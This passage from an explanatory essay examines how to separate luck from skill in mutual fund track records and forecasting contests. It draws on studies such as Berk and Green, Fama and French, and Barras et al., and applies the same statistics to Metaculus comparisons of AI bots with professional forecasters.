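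- SPIVA treats every fund that closes as having underperformed, while they used its results up to the closure.
- They weighted funds by assets, so that a fund with $10 billion counts for more than one with $10 million.
- They compared active funds with index funds that savers could buy, which charge fees, instead of with an index, which has no costs.

With these changes, 43% of the money in US equity funds outperformed over the five years to 2024, compared with SPIVA's figure of 15%. For high-yield bond funds, the figure rose from 46% to 86%. These numbers come from the Investment Adviser Association's press release *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026). The association represents investment firms, and its Active Managers Council, which promotes active management, supported the study. S&P has the opposite interest because it earns fees from funds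 that track its indices.

The third change is fair, because savers cannot buy an index without paying something. The second switches from a share of funds (SPIVA's 15%) to a share of money (the 43%), so the gap between the two figures partly reflects better results at large funds. Even on the critics' figures, most of the money in US equity funds did worse than the passive alternative. Neither calculation compares one period with the next, so neither can show whether a saver could have picked the better funds in advance.

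### Why skilled managers may show no persistence

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that weak persistence does not imply that good results are mostly luck, although many researchers have drawn that conclusion. In their model, as at Peter Lynch's Magellan fund, success attracts money, and a larger fund earns a lower alpha because its bigger trades move prices against it and the manager has to spread good ideas over more money.

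In the simplest version of the model, a client's expected return above the benchmark is

expected alpha after fees = m − a × q − f

Clients expect the manager to earn an alpha of m on the first dollar. Each additional dollar lowers the return on every dollar by a, and the fee is f. Money flows in or out until the expected alpha after fees, m − aq − f, is zero, where q is the fund's size. The size therefore settles at q = (m − f) / a.

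This example uses Berk and Green's values for skill, luck and fees. Clients expect a new manager to earn 6.5% on the first dollar, and managers differ around that average with a standard deviation of 6%. Luck has a yearly standard deviation of 20%, and the fee is 1.5%. If we also assume that each $100 million lowers the return by 1 percentage point, the fund starts at (6.5 − 1.5) ÷ 1 = 5 units of $100 million, or $500 million.

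Now suppose the fund beats the benchmark by 20 points in its first year. Clients know that most of this is probably luck. The share they should credit to skill is the variance of skill divided by the total variance, 0.06² ÷ (0.06² + 0.20²) = 0.083. They raise their estimate of the manager's first-dollar alpha by about 1.65 points and add money. If the fund had trailed by 20 points, they would have lowered their estimate by the same amount and taken money out.

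| | At the start | After winning by 20 points | After losing by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected alpha on the first dollar | 6.5% | 8.15% | 4.85% |
| Size of the fund | $500 million | $665 million | $335 million |
| Cost of size, per dollar | 5% | 6.65% | 3.35% |
| Fee | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Expected alpha after fees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected gain over the benchmark before fees | $7.5 million | $10 million | $5 million |

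A persistence test on many such funds would show no persistence, because winners and losers both have an expected alpha of zero in the second year. Yet the winners are more skilled on average, and they take twice as many dollars out of the market. Testing returns before fees would give the same result, because the expected alpha before fees is 1.5% in every column.

In the full version of the model, managers keep size from ruining their returns by investing only the best amount actively and putting the rest in the index, while charging the same fee on all of it. Successful funds therefore resemble the index more closely as they grow. Berk and Green chose the values for skill so that the model roughly matched how often real funds close and how strongly clients chase past returns. These values imply that about 80% of managers could earn more than their fee on the first dollar they manage.

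That figure depends heavily on the assumption that clients are rational. Clients do chase past returns, as the model predicts, but they would also do so if they mistook luck for skill. Rational clients would leave a bad fund until it had shrunk enough to match the benchmark or closed, but Carhart's bottom tenth kept underperforming, so some clients evidently stayed. The average fund in Jensen's and Carhart's samples also had a negative alpha after costs, whereas the model predicts zero. Part of that shortfall may arise because the benchmarks bear no trading costs.

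Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green made a mathematical error in how they treat a fund whose investment returns push it away from its best size. Farnsworth proposes a different model, in which clients learn about a manager's skill partly by comparing the fund with its peers.

Weak persistence still doesn't show that managers lack skill. Alpha would show little persistence if no managers were skilled, but also if clients quickly found the skilled ones and invested with them. Telling these cases apart requires a measure that is still higher for more skilled managers after the money has arrived.

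### Measuring skill in dollars

Value added, which Berk and van Binsbergen prefer to alpha, is such a measure because it counts dollars. It equals the manager's fees plus whatever clients gain or lose against the benchmark. In the example above, clients expect to gain nothing, so value added equals the fees and is twice as high for the winner as for the loser.

Berk and van Binsbergen studied more than 6,000 funds, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Research Spotlight* (2019). They found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year and that large differences between funds lasted for as long as ten years. Funds that collected more in fees also tended to add more value later, which suggests that clients can recognize skill to some extent. But clients gained little, because the average alpha after fees in a 2013 draft of the paper was within 0.03% a month of zero, whether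 funds were weighted equally or by size.

These results are the best evidence against the view that good fund records are all luck. They are open to several objections:

- **The average hides most funds.** CXO Advisory, a research site for investors, reports that the mean value added was $270,000 a month but the median was −$20,000. More than half of the funds therefore lost money against the benchmark even before fees, and a minority of successful funds accounts for the positive average.
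- **Part of the value is not stock picking.** The benchmark is the set of Vanguard index funds that clients could have bought at the time, after Vanguard's fees. In the draft, about half of the average fund's value added came from diversification, which an index fund also provides, and the other half from choosing shares or timing the market.
- **Value added mixes skill with size.** If the manager in the example actively invested $650 million, the cost of size would be 6.5% and the expected value added would be zero, although the manager would be as skilled as before. A low figure can mean too much money instead of too little skill.

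Using value added also does not shorten the record needed to judge one manager. If a $10 billion fund's return varies around its benchmark with a standard deviation of 6% a year, luck moves its value added by about $600 million in a typical year. If the fund's size is constant, value added is its alpha before fees multiplied by a fixed dollar amount. This scales the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so the t-statistic does not change.

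## The case for reading a record against those of other managers

A good record is more likely to reflect skill when skill is common among the managers who could have produced it. Suppose 1,000 managers each have a 16-year record, and skilled managers have a 50% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. If 200 are skilled, about 100 skilled managers and 20 unskilled but lucky ones will reach it, so a manager with such a record is probably skilled. If only 20 are skilled, about 10 skilled managers and 25 unskilled but lucky ones will reach it, so the same record is more likely to be luck.

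Researchers can use thousands of records together to learn which of these cases is closer to the truth. On this view, they should first estimate how much skill varies among managers, then use that estimate to interpret each record.

### How much of the spread luck explains

Cochrane describes the basic comparison. If luck moves a fund's yearly return by a standard deviation of σ, then the average returns of unskilled funds over T years should differ from one another by about σ/√T. If the real averages differ by more than that, some funds must be better or worse than others. Luck and skill are independent, so their variances add:

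variance of the records = variance of skill + variance of luck

Suppose luck has a yearly standard deviation of 6 points and every fund has ten years of returns. Luck alone would give the funds' ten-year averages a standard deviation of 6 ÷ √10 = 1.90 points. If the observed standard deviation is 2.15, true skill has a standard deviation of √(2.15² − 1.90²), or about 1 point. The gap between 1.90 and 2.15 is small, but with 1,000 independent funds the standard error of the 2.15 is only about 0.05. Many funds can therefore make up for short records when estimating how much skill varies across the group, although the result doesn't identify the skilled managers.

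Real funds don't fit this calculation neatly, because they have records of different lengths, take different amounts of risk and sometimes have extreme returns that a normal curve would make very rare. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?*, therefore used a bootstrap, a method that simulates luck by reshuffling the funds' own returns. Fama and French used a different version, which works as follows:

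1. Estimate each fund's alpha and its t-statistic.
2. Subtract the estimated alpha from each of the fund's monthly returns. The fund keeps its real ups and downs, but its average return above the benchmark is now exactly zero.
3. Build an artificial history by drawing 273 months at random from the 273 months between January 1984 and September 2006. Each month goes back into the pool after the draw, so some months appear several times and others never.
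4. Estimate every fund's alpha and t-statistic again from the artificial history. Since no fund has any true alpha, all the differences between them are luck.
5. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times, and compare the real t-statistics with the simulated ones at each point in the ranking.

### Two studies that disagreed

In a 2005 draft, Kosowski and colleagues studied 1,788 US equity funds that had at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. They calculated that luck alone would give nine of these funds an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 funds had one. Among funds with an alpha above 7%, they estimated that half of the managers were skilled and half were lucky. Most of the skill was in funds that buy growth shares, and there was less of it after 1990. They also found that the top tenth of funds kept some of their advantage in later years, contrary to Carhart's result.

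Fama and French applied their version to 3,156 funds from 1984 to 2006 and found much less skill. This table compares the real t-statistics with the average from the simulations, using a benchmark that includes the market, size and value:

| Place in the ranking | Luck alone | Real funds, after expenses | Real funds, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
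| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After expenses, the real funds did worse than luck alone would produce almost everywhere in the ranking. A fund near the 90th percentile beat its benchmark by more than 3.3% a year over its time in the sample, but the fund in that position would usually have done even better if every manager had been just good enough to cover costs. Fama and French conclude that most funds near the 90th percentile have a negative true alpha. Results at the very top are consistent with managers exactly covering their costs, but fall short of that once momentum is added to the benchmark. Some managers are skilled, but they are mixed in with lucky ones, so a client who bought the top 3% of funds could expect to do about as well as in a low-cost index fund.

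Before expenses, both ends of the ranking are more extreme than luck alone would make them, so some managers are better than the benchmark and some are worse. To measure how much they differ, Fama and French repeated the simulations after giving each fund a true alpha drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. They tried several standard deviations, and 1.25% a year best reproduced the real ranking, with a plausible range of 0.75% to 1.75%. At 1.25%, about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year before expenses, and about one in forty has one above 2.5%.

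### Why the two methods err in opposite directions

The studies disagree partly because they covered different years. When Fama and French applied their own method to 1975–2002, they found more skill than in 1984–2006. They suggest that skilled managers may later have left for hedge funds, that a crowd of mediocre newcomers may have made the good ones harder to detect, or that the older data may be less reliable.

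The methods also simulate luck differently. Kosowski and colleagues drew each fund's surprises separately, as if the funds' luck were unrelated. But funds with similar holdings often do well together in a way that the benchmark doesn't capture. Separate draws almost never produce such a cluster, so the simulated range of luck is too narrow and a real cluster looks like skill. Fama and French avoid this by using the same random months for every fund. With separate draws, the real 95th percentile was higher than the simulated one in more than 99% of runs. When Fama and French used shared months for the same years and the same selection of funds, the figure fell to 82%, and it fell to 68% when they also included funds with short records.

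Blake, Caulfield and colleagues applied both methods to UK equity funds in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2017). Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck when months were drawn separately for each fund, and all of them failed when the same months were drawn for every fund.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns: Reexamining the Evidence*, tested the methods on data in which they knew which funds had skill. They took real fund returns, removed all the alphas and then gave a chosen share of the funds an alpha of known size. When no fund had any skill, Kosowski's method should have raised a false alarm in 5% of trials. It did so in 8.5% when they looked only at the best fund, and in 23.2% when they looked at the 90th percentile.

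Fama and French's original method had the opposite problem of missing skill that existed. Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds an information ratio of 0.75 over five years, which would be impressive for a real manager. The method detected the presence of skilled funds in at most 15% of trials, even at a 10% false-alarm rate.

The cause was funds with very short records. Fama and French included any fund with at least eight months of returns. Each artificial history uses the same random months for every fund, so a fund with only 23 months of returns may appear in one for as few as 11. A regression on 11 months can easily produce a very large t-statistic by chance, and these results raise the level that real funds have to beat. Missing months make extreme t-statistics much more common, while extra months hardly change how often they occur. The funds that appear for too many months therefore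 don't offset those that appear for too few, although Fama and French had expected them to.

Harvey and Liu recommend keeping the shared months and either requiring 60 months of returns or discarding simulated t-statistics that are implausible for the fund. With these corrections, their results for real funds lie between those of the two earlier studies. Fama and French also used the same short records to estimate that true skill has a standard deviation of 1.25%, so that figure may be somewhat low.

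Even the corrected test often misses skill. With 60 months of returns for every fund, it detected the skilled 5% in at most 22% of trials. The best t-statistic among the skilled funds averaged 2.94, only slightly above the luckiest unskilled fund's average of 2.65. The highest alpha among the unskilled funds was, on average, larger than the highest among the skilled funds, because there were many more unskilled funds. An investor who picked the fund with the highest five-year alpha would therefore often have picked an unskilled one.

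### Estimating how many managers are skilled

These bootstrap tests check whether any funds have skill, not how many do. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many funds were skilled by dividing funds into three groups by their true alpha after costs: skilled (above zero), zero-alpha and unskilled (below zero).

Their method uses each fund's p-value, which is the chance that a zero-alpha fund would have a t-statistic at least as far from zero in either direction. For zero-alpha funds, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For skilled and unskilled funds, they should cluster near 0. Nearly all funds with high p-values should therefore be zero-alpha funds, and counting them shows how many zero-alpha funds there are in total:

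share of zero-alpha funds = share of funds with a p-value above λ / (1 − λ)

Here λ is a cutoff such as 0.6. If 30% of funds have p-values above 0.6, the zero-alpha share is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%.

The next step is to subtract the lucky funds from the apparent winners. In an example from Barras and colleagues, 5.6% of all funds have a t-statistic above 1.65. Zero-alpha funds make up 75% of the total, and each has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.65 by luck, so lucky funds are 0.75 × 5% = 3.75% of all funds. The remaining 1.85% are skilled. Two thirds of the apparent winners were therefore lucky.

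Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 US equity funds from 1975 to 2006:

| | Skilled | Zero-alpha | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| After expenses | 0.6% | 75.4% | 24.0% |
| Before expenses | 9.6% | 85.9% | 4.5% |

The estimated 0.6% share of skilled funds is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate from data available in early 1990 was 14.4%, so skill that covers costs seems to have become much rarer. The method still had some practical value. A portfolio of top-ranked funds, chosen anew each year from 1980, earned a statistically significant alpha of 1.45% a year. The selection was stricter when luck explained more of the apparent winners.

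Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argue that the method greatly exaggerates the share of zero-alpha funds. The method relies on skilled funds having p-values near 0, but fund returns are too noisy for that. A typical fund's return varies around its benchmark by about 2.2% a month, and the average fund has 180 months of data, so the standard error of its alpha is about 2% a year. A fund with a true alpha of 2% therefore has an expected t-statistic of only 1 and a roughly one-in-three chance of a p-value above 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method estimates the number of zero-alpha funds by doubling the number with p-values above the cutoff, so it counts about 65% of these skilled funds as zero-alpha. It counts 90% of funds with a true alpha of 1% as zero-alpha.

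Adding more funds does not help. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou compare it to weighing more people on a biased scale. Longer records help, but if true alphas are around 1%, even 200 years may not be enough. In one simulation where 6% of funds had zero alpha and the rest had alphas of plus or minus 1%, the method estimated the zero-alpha share at 80%.

They also point out that the published results contradict each other. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have a positive alpha before expenses. The method finds that only about 10% do.

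*Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*, the reply by Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020), shows that the bias is smaller under other reasonable assumptions. With data up to 2018, they put the chance of misclassifying a fund with an alpha of 2% at 32% instead of 65%. They advise care when samples are small. According to Maryland Smith (2020), the business school where Wermers teaches, they also defend the method as simple and fast and say the alternatives require more assumptions. *Mutual Funds Conditional Performance Free of Data Snooping Bias* describes a later version of the method that also uses fund characteristics. In simulations, this version detects more of the skilled funds when those characteristics are informative.

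The criticism is convincing about the 75.4%. Even with a 32% error rate, the test counts about a third of the funds with a 2% alpha as having none, and smaller alphas are even harder to detect. The 0.6% is best read as the share of funds whose alpha after costs is large enough to stand out. It is a poor guide to how many managers have a small advantage.

### How far to trust one record

Once researchers have estimated how skill varies, a client can combine that estimate with a manager's own record. Let m be the average alpha of the group, s the standard deviation of true alpha within it, v the yearly standard deviation of luck and T the number of years in the record. A natural estimate of the manager's true alpha is a weighted average of the record and the group:

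estimate = w × record + (1 − w) × m

The best weight w makes the expected squared error as small as possible. The error has two independent sources. Luck in the record contributes w²v²/T, and the manager's real difference from the group contributes (1 − w)²s². Their sum is smallest when w × v²/T = (1 − w) × s², which gives

w = s² / (s² + v²/T)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each record toward the group average. The pull is stronger when the record is noisier. The clients in Berk and Green's model use the same formula to update their view of a manager.

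With s = 1.5% and v = 6%, the weight reaches one half when v²/T equals s², which takes 36 ÷ 2.25 = 16 years. Suppose a manager has beaten the benchmark by 4% a year for five years, and the group average is zero before fees. The weight is 2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 7.2) = 0.24, so the best estimate of the manager's alpha is just under 1%. If the same 4% average had lasted for 16 years, the estimate would be 2%.

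The answer changes a great deal with s:

| Spread of true skill (s) | Weight after 5 years | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 20 years | Years until half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 64 |
| 1.25% | 18% | 30% | 46% | 23 |
| 1.5% | 24% | 38% | 56% | 16 |
| 2% | 36% | 53% | 69% | 9 |

Fama and French's best estimate of s is 1.25%, and the bottom of their range is 0.75%. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou cite an earlier estimate of about 2% by Jones and Shanken. The published estimates therefore give a range of 9 to 64 years, which is a serious weakness of this approach. The yearly noise matters as much as s. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou use noise of 2.2% a month for a typical fund, which is about 7.7% a year and would raise the 16 years to about 26.

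Two other findings suggest that the formula is realistic. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* reports that research by the finance professor Bradford Cornell agrees with earlier work that attributed about 92% of the differences between funds' results to noise. That leaves a weight of 8% for a one-year record, compared with 6% from the formula when s is 1.5%. The formula also explains how a fund can beat its benchmark by 3.3% a year and still have a negative expected alpha. The average standard error in Fama and French's data was 3.4% a year, so with s = 1.25% the record gets a weight of 12%. The other 88% goes to the average fund's result, which was about 0.9% below its benchmark after costs, so the estimate is about −0.4%.

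### Deciding before a record is significant

The manager with the 4% lead over five years has a t-statistic of only 1.5, so a researcher would not call the result significant. Yet if s is 1.5%, there is about a 77% chance that the manager's true alpha before fees is positive. If the fund charges half a percentage point more than an index fund, the client can expect to earn about 0.45% a year more than in the index fund and has a 64% chance of coming out ahead in the long run. If it charges a full point more, the chance of coming out ahead falls slightly below half, and the index fund is the better choice.

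Suppose instead that the client must choose between this manager and another who charges the same fee and matched the benchmark over the same five years. If the two managers' luck was independent, the one with the better record has about a 70% chance of being more skilled.

A threshold of 2 makes sense for a researcher who wants to avoid announcing false discoveries. But a saver has to put the money somewhere, and wrongly choosing the index can cost as much as wrongly choosing the fund. When the two mistakes cost about the same, the sensible rule is to choose the option with the higher expected return, even if its advantage is uncertain. The saver should require stronger evidence when a mistake is expensive to reverse, for example when selling the old fund would trigger a large tax bill.

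This rule isn't always easier to satisfy than a t-statistic of 2. If the average fund trails the index by 1% a year after costs, a manager's record must be good enough to overcome that handicap. The expected alpha is zero when the manager's lead after costs equals v² / (T × s²) percentage points a year. With v = 6%, the required leads are:

| Spread of true skill (s) | Lead needed over 5 years | Lead needed over 20 years |
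|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 12.8% a year (t = 4.8) | 3.2% a year (t = 2.4) |
| 1.25% | 4.6% a year (t = 1.7) | 1.2% a year (t = 0.9) |
| 1.5% | 3.2% a year (t = 1.2) | 0.8% a year (t = 0.6) |
| 2% | 1.8% a year (t = 0.7) | 0.5% a year (t = 0.3) |

A client can reasonably act on a record that is far from statistically significant if skill varies widely among managers. But if skill varies little, even a t-statistic of 4 over five years is not enough, because the record is still more likely to come from extreme luck than from extreme skill.

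These calculations assume that skill follows a normal curve. If most managers have no skill and a few have a lot, moderate records deserve less trust and extreme ones deserve more. In the example Barras and colleagues use to explain their method, 75% of funds have zero alpha and 2% have an alpha of 3.8%. The skilled funds have an expected t-statistic of 3. A fund with a t-statistic of 2 then has about an 11% chance of being skilled, and one with a t-statistic of 3 has about a 71% chance.

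The choice of comparison group also affects the answer. Kosowski and colleagues found more skill among growth funds than among income funds, so the same record would justify more confidence in a growth manager than in an income manager. But a client can define the group in many ways, and a narrow group contains fewer funds from which to estimate s.

### What holdings and trades add

A fund's return combines the results of many decisions, and examining them can show where the return came from. Kosowski and colleagues compared the returns of the shares that funds held with those of similar shares. The top-ranked funds did slightly better on this measure than on returns after costs, so their success came mainly from choosing shares. The shares held by the bottom-ranked funds did about as well as the benchmark, which suggests that costs explain most of these funds' poor results.

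Iskoz and Wang (2003), in *How to Tell if a Money Manager Knows More?*, use trading records to test whether a manager has information that other investors lack. In their main example, a manager can hold cash or one risky share, whose price change each week is

price change = average change + signal + surprise

An uninformed manager always holds the same number of shares. An informed manager sees in advance a signal that explains only 1% of the variance in weekly price changes, and buys more shares when the signal is good. The share gains 12% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%.

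If the informed manager trades moderately on the signal, her weekly Sharpe ratio is 0.148, compared with 0.111 for the uninformed manager. If she trades five times as aggressively, her ratio falls to about his, although she knows just as much as before. Her returns now include occasional very large gains, and the Sharpe ratio penalizes large gains as well as large losses.

Her positions still reveal what she knows. Iskoz and Wang split the weeks by whether she held more or less than her average position, then compare the price changes that followed. If she had no useful information, the two sets would follow the same distribution. Because the test compares whole distributions, it can also detect a manager who predicts the market's volatility but not its direction. It does not require a benchmark or any other model of risk.

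The test still needs a long record if the signal is weak. A signal that explains 1% of the variance has a correlation of 0.1 with the price change, so the test needs about (2 ÷ 0.1)² = 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Including the manager's forecasts for many shares could shorten this, but only if those forecasts are largely independent.

Iskoz and Wang note that their test can identify a manager with useful information but does not measure how much that information is worth to an investor, so it cannot rank managers or show whether one deserves the fee. Positions also show a manager's expectations only indirectly, since a large holding may reflect either strong confidence or a high tolerance for risk.

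## The case that forecasting skill shows within a year

A forecaster can answer a hundred questions in the time it takes an investor to add one year of returns to a record. Many people who study forecasting therefore care more about how many independent judgments a record contains than how many years it covers. On this view, a year of frequent forecasting can provide more evidence of skill than a career of managing money.

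### Counting judgments instead of years

Richard Grinold gave investors a formula for this idea in 1989, which he called the fundamental law of active management. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, writes it as

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information coefficient is the correlation between a manager's forecasts and the outcomes. It is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone with perfect foresight. Breadth is the number of independent bets the manager makes in a year. Because luck partly cancels out across independent bets, a manager who makes 100 bets a year has an information ratio ten times that of an equally skilled manager who makes one.

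Since the t-statistic is the information ratio times the square root of the number of years, it follows that

t-statistic = information coefficient × √(total number of independent bets)

For a given skill per bet, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of bets rather than the number of years, so a fast trader can show that skill much sooner than a manager who makes few bets.

It is hard to know how many of an investor's bets are independent. *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?* (Polakow and Gebbie, 2018) considers an investor who is right 60% of the time. This investor's information ratio is 0.2 with one bet, 0.45 with five independent bets, and 0.90 with twenty. Polakow and Gebbie then examined daily returns for 41 of the most heavily traded shares in Johannesburg and found at most eight independent sources of variation. Gold miners tended to move together,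 and so did banks. Adding government bonds raised the number to nine, and adding 13 international assets raised it to 13.

Suppose the investor bets on all 41 shares once a year. If the bets were independent, the information ratio would be about 1.28, and the expected t-statistic would reach 2 in less than two and a half years. With only eight independent bets, the ratio is 0.57 and reaching 2 takes twelve and a half years. Counting each share as an independent bet would therefore make the record look five times as informative as it is. Polakow and Gebbie also doubt that an investor can stay as accurate while adding bets, since someone who understands a South African manufacturer may know little about Chinese private companies.

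Accuracy may also vary over time in a way that affects all of a manager's bets at once. Menchero describes a version of the law by Ding and Martin that allows for this. If c is the average information coefficient, d its standard deviation from period to period, and N the number of bets in each period, then

information ratio = c√N / √(1 − c² + N × d²)

Suppose the periods are years, c is 0.05 and d is 0.1. The information ratio is 0.35 with 100 bets a year and 0.48 with 1,000. It can't exceed c ÷ d = 0.5 however many bets the manager makes, because a bad year for the method is bad for every bet. The manager therefore needs at least 16 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

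A forecaster who answers questions about elections, epidemics, court cases and car sales is more likely to make nearly independent judgments.

### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which looked for people who could do better.

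The project competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for a total of about 500 questions on world events, most of which resolved within a year. The project ranked the volunteers by Brier score and named the top 2% each year "superforecasters".

*Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports a correlation of about 0.65 between forecasters' results in one year and the next. About 70% of superforecasters were still in the top 2% a year later, compared with the 2% expected from luck alone.

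If skill is stable and luck is independent from year to year, the correlation between two yearly records equals the weight that a one-year record deserves in the shrinkage formula. A forecaster's one-year record therefore gets a weight of 65%. With the earlier example's figures for funds, a fund manager would need about 30 years of returns to reach the same weight.

The 70% figure probably overstates how well individual skill lasts. With a correlation of 0.65 and normally distributed scores, only about 27% of the top 2% of forecasters would stay in the top 2% the next year. After the first year, the project put superforecasters on teams together, which probably helped them stay ahead.

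### Professionals against bots

Contests that the forecasting site Metaculus runs between professional forecasters and AI systems show how many questions a comparison needs. According to Metaculus, 96 bots answered a long list of questions in the second quarter of 2025, and ten professionals answered a random sample of them. The organizers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. They used the rest of the list to choose the ten best bots, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts on 93 questions that hadn't been used to choose the bots.

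The contest uses a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave 60% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7), or about −15. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

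The bots averaged −20.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −28.63 to −11.41. The t-statistic was about −4.6, so the professionals' lead was clear after a few months. The conditions favored the professionals in some ways, since they had two days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had two hours.

The gap then almost disappeared. In spring 2026, the bot team averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it averaged −0.26 in the summer. The professionals have scored higher in all six contests since 2024, but neither of their 2026 leads was statistically significant.

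The intervals show how many questions it would take to establish gaps of this size. The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, which implies a standard error of about 1.82. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points on a single question. If s is this standard deviation and g is the true gap, then

questions needed = (t × s / g)²

| Contest | Gap | Standard deviation per question | Questions for an expected t of 2 | Questions for 80% power |
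|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | 42 | 17 | 34 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 18 | about 850 | about 1,650 |
| Summer 2026, with spring's standard deviation | 0.26 | 18 | about 20,000 | about 38,000 |

The summer figures are probably too low. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If there were again about 100 questions, the standard deviation was about 32 points. Reaching an expected t-statistic of 2 would then take about 60,000 questions.

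With three contests a year and about 100 shared questions in each, Metaculus would need almost three years to collect 850 questions and more than 65 years to collect 20,000, about as long a record as French's imaginary hedge fund manager needs. Forecasters can show a large advantage within months, but a small one can take decades to show, as it can in investing.

But a small gap matters less in forecasting than in investing, where it compounds over the years. A gap of 0.26 points means one team's probabilities for the actual outcomes were typically about a quarter of a percent higher than the other's. Few users would care which of the two teams they consulted. The results also rule out large gaps. If the true difference in the spring had been 10 points, roughly what it was in 2024, a result of −1.25 would have been very unlikely.

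The bots also change too quickly for the same competitors to face each other for 65 years. A bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024. Metaculus changed it only slightly after that, but newer models overtook it, and it came 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025.

### Finding good forecasters and ranking them

Showing that a forecaster is good takes far fewer questions than showing which of several good forecasters is best. The winning bot in spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, scored an average of 18.9 points against the other bots over 288 questions, with an interval from 15.2 to 22.6. This gives a t-statistic of about 10 after four months. A fund manager with an information ratio of 0.5 would need 400 years to reach an expected t-statistic that high.

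The same contest did not show which professionals were more skilled. On the 99 shared questions, the highest scorer averaged 25.3 points (interval 18.9 to 31.7) and the lowest averaged 18.6 (interval 10.5 to 26.6). The lowest scorer could easily be as skilled as the highest. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. Such counts can change a lot from one contest to the next when the competitors are this close.

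The choice of measure also matters. In the spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, which would be very unlikely if each side had an even chance on each one. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were close. A user who wants the team that is usually closer would choose the professionals with some confidence, but one who mainly fears large errors would have no clear reason to.

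Large errors can decide a ranking because logarithmic scoring penalizes them heavily. In the first contest, one bot lost 383 points on a single question by giving a 1% chance to an event that happened. The median bot had given it 62%. Partway through the contest, the bot that lost those points ranked 40th among the bots but first in the comparison with the professionals, which left out that question because they had not answered it. Metaculus attributes such differences mostly to noise.

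### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest held every season. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the contest has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal, and that the results involve a lot of luck. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. AI systems took the first two places in the summer contest, which ended in September. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won before.

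A win over fifty questions is weak evidence about who is best. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that on August 20 a bot called laertes led with about 661 points and a human was second with 621. If the difference between two competitors' scores varies by 18 points per question, as it did for the two teams in the spring, luck would typically separate their totals by 18 × √50, or about 130 points. The difference between individuals probably varies more. A lead of 40 points therefore hardly affects the odds that laertes was the better forecaster. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches, but also thinks it is no longer easy to dismiss AI forecasters.

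Ranks in the Cup also depend on who counts as a competitor. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that only 54 people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those 54. Since entrants add up points over all their questions, most of the other 1,000 or so ranked lower partly because they had answered so few.

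### Questions that share their luck

All these calculations treat the questions as independent. Metaculus gives an example of questions that are not. It asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox before January 2025. If the disease spread widely, many of the answers would be yes, and if health authorities contained it, most would be no. A single good judgment or lucky guess about the general risk would therefore help a forecaster do well on nearly all 15 questions.

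Suppose every pair of scores in a record has a correlation of r. The variance of the average of n scores is then

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For independent scores it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent questions the record is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Questions | Worth if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.05 | Worth if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
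| 100 | 50 | 17 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5 |
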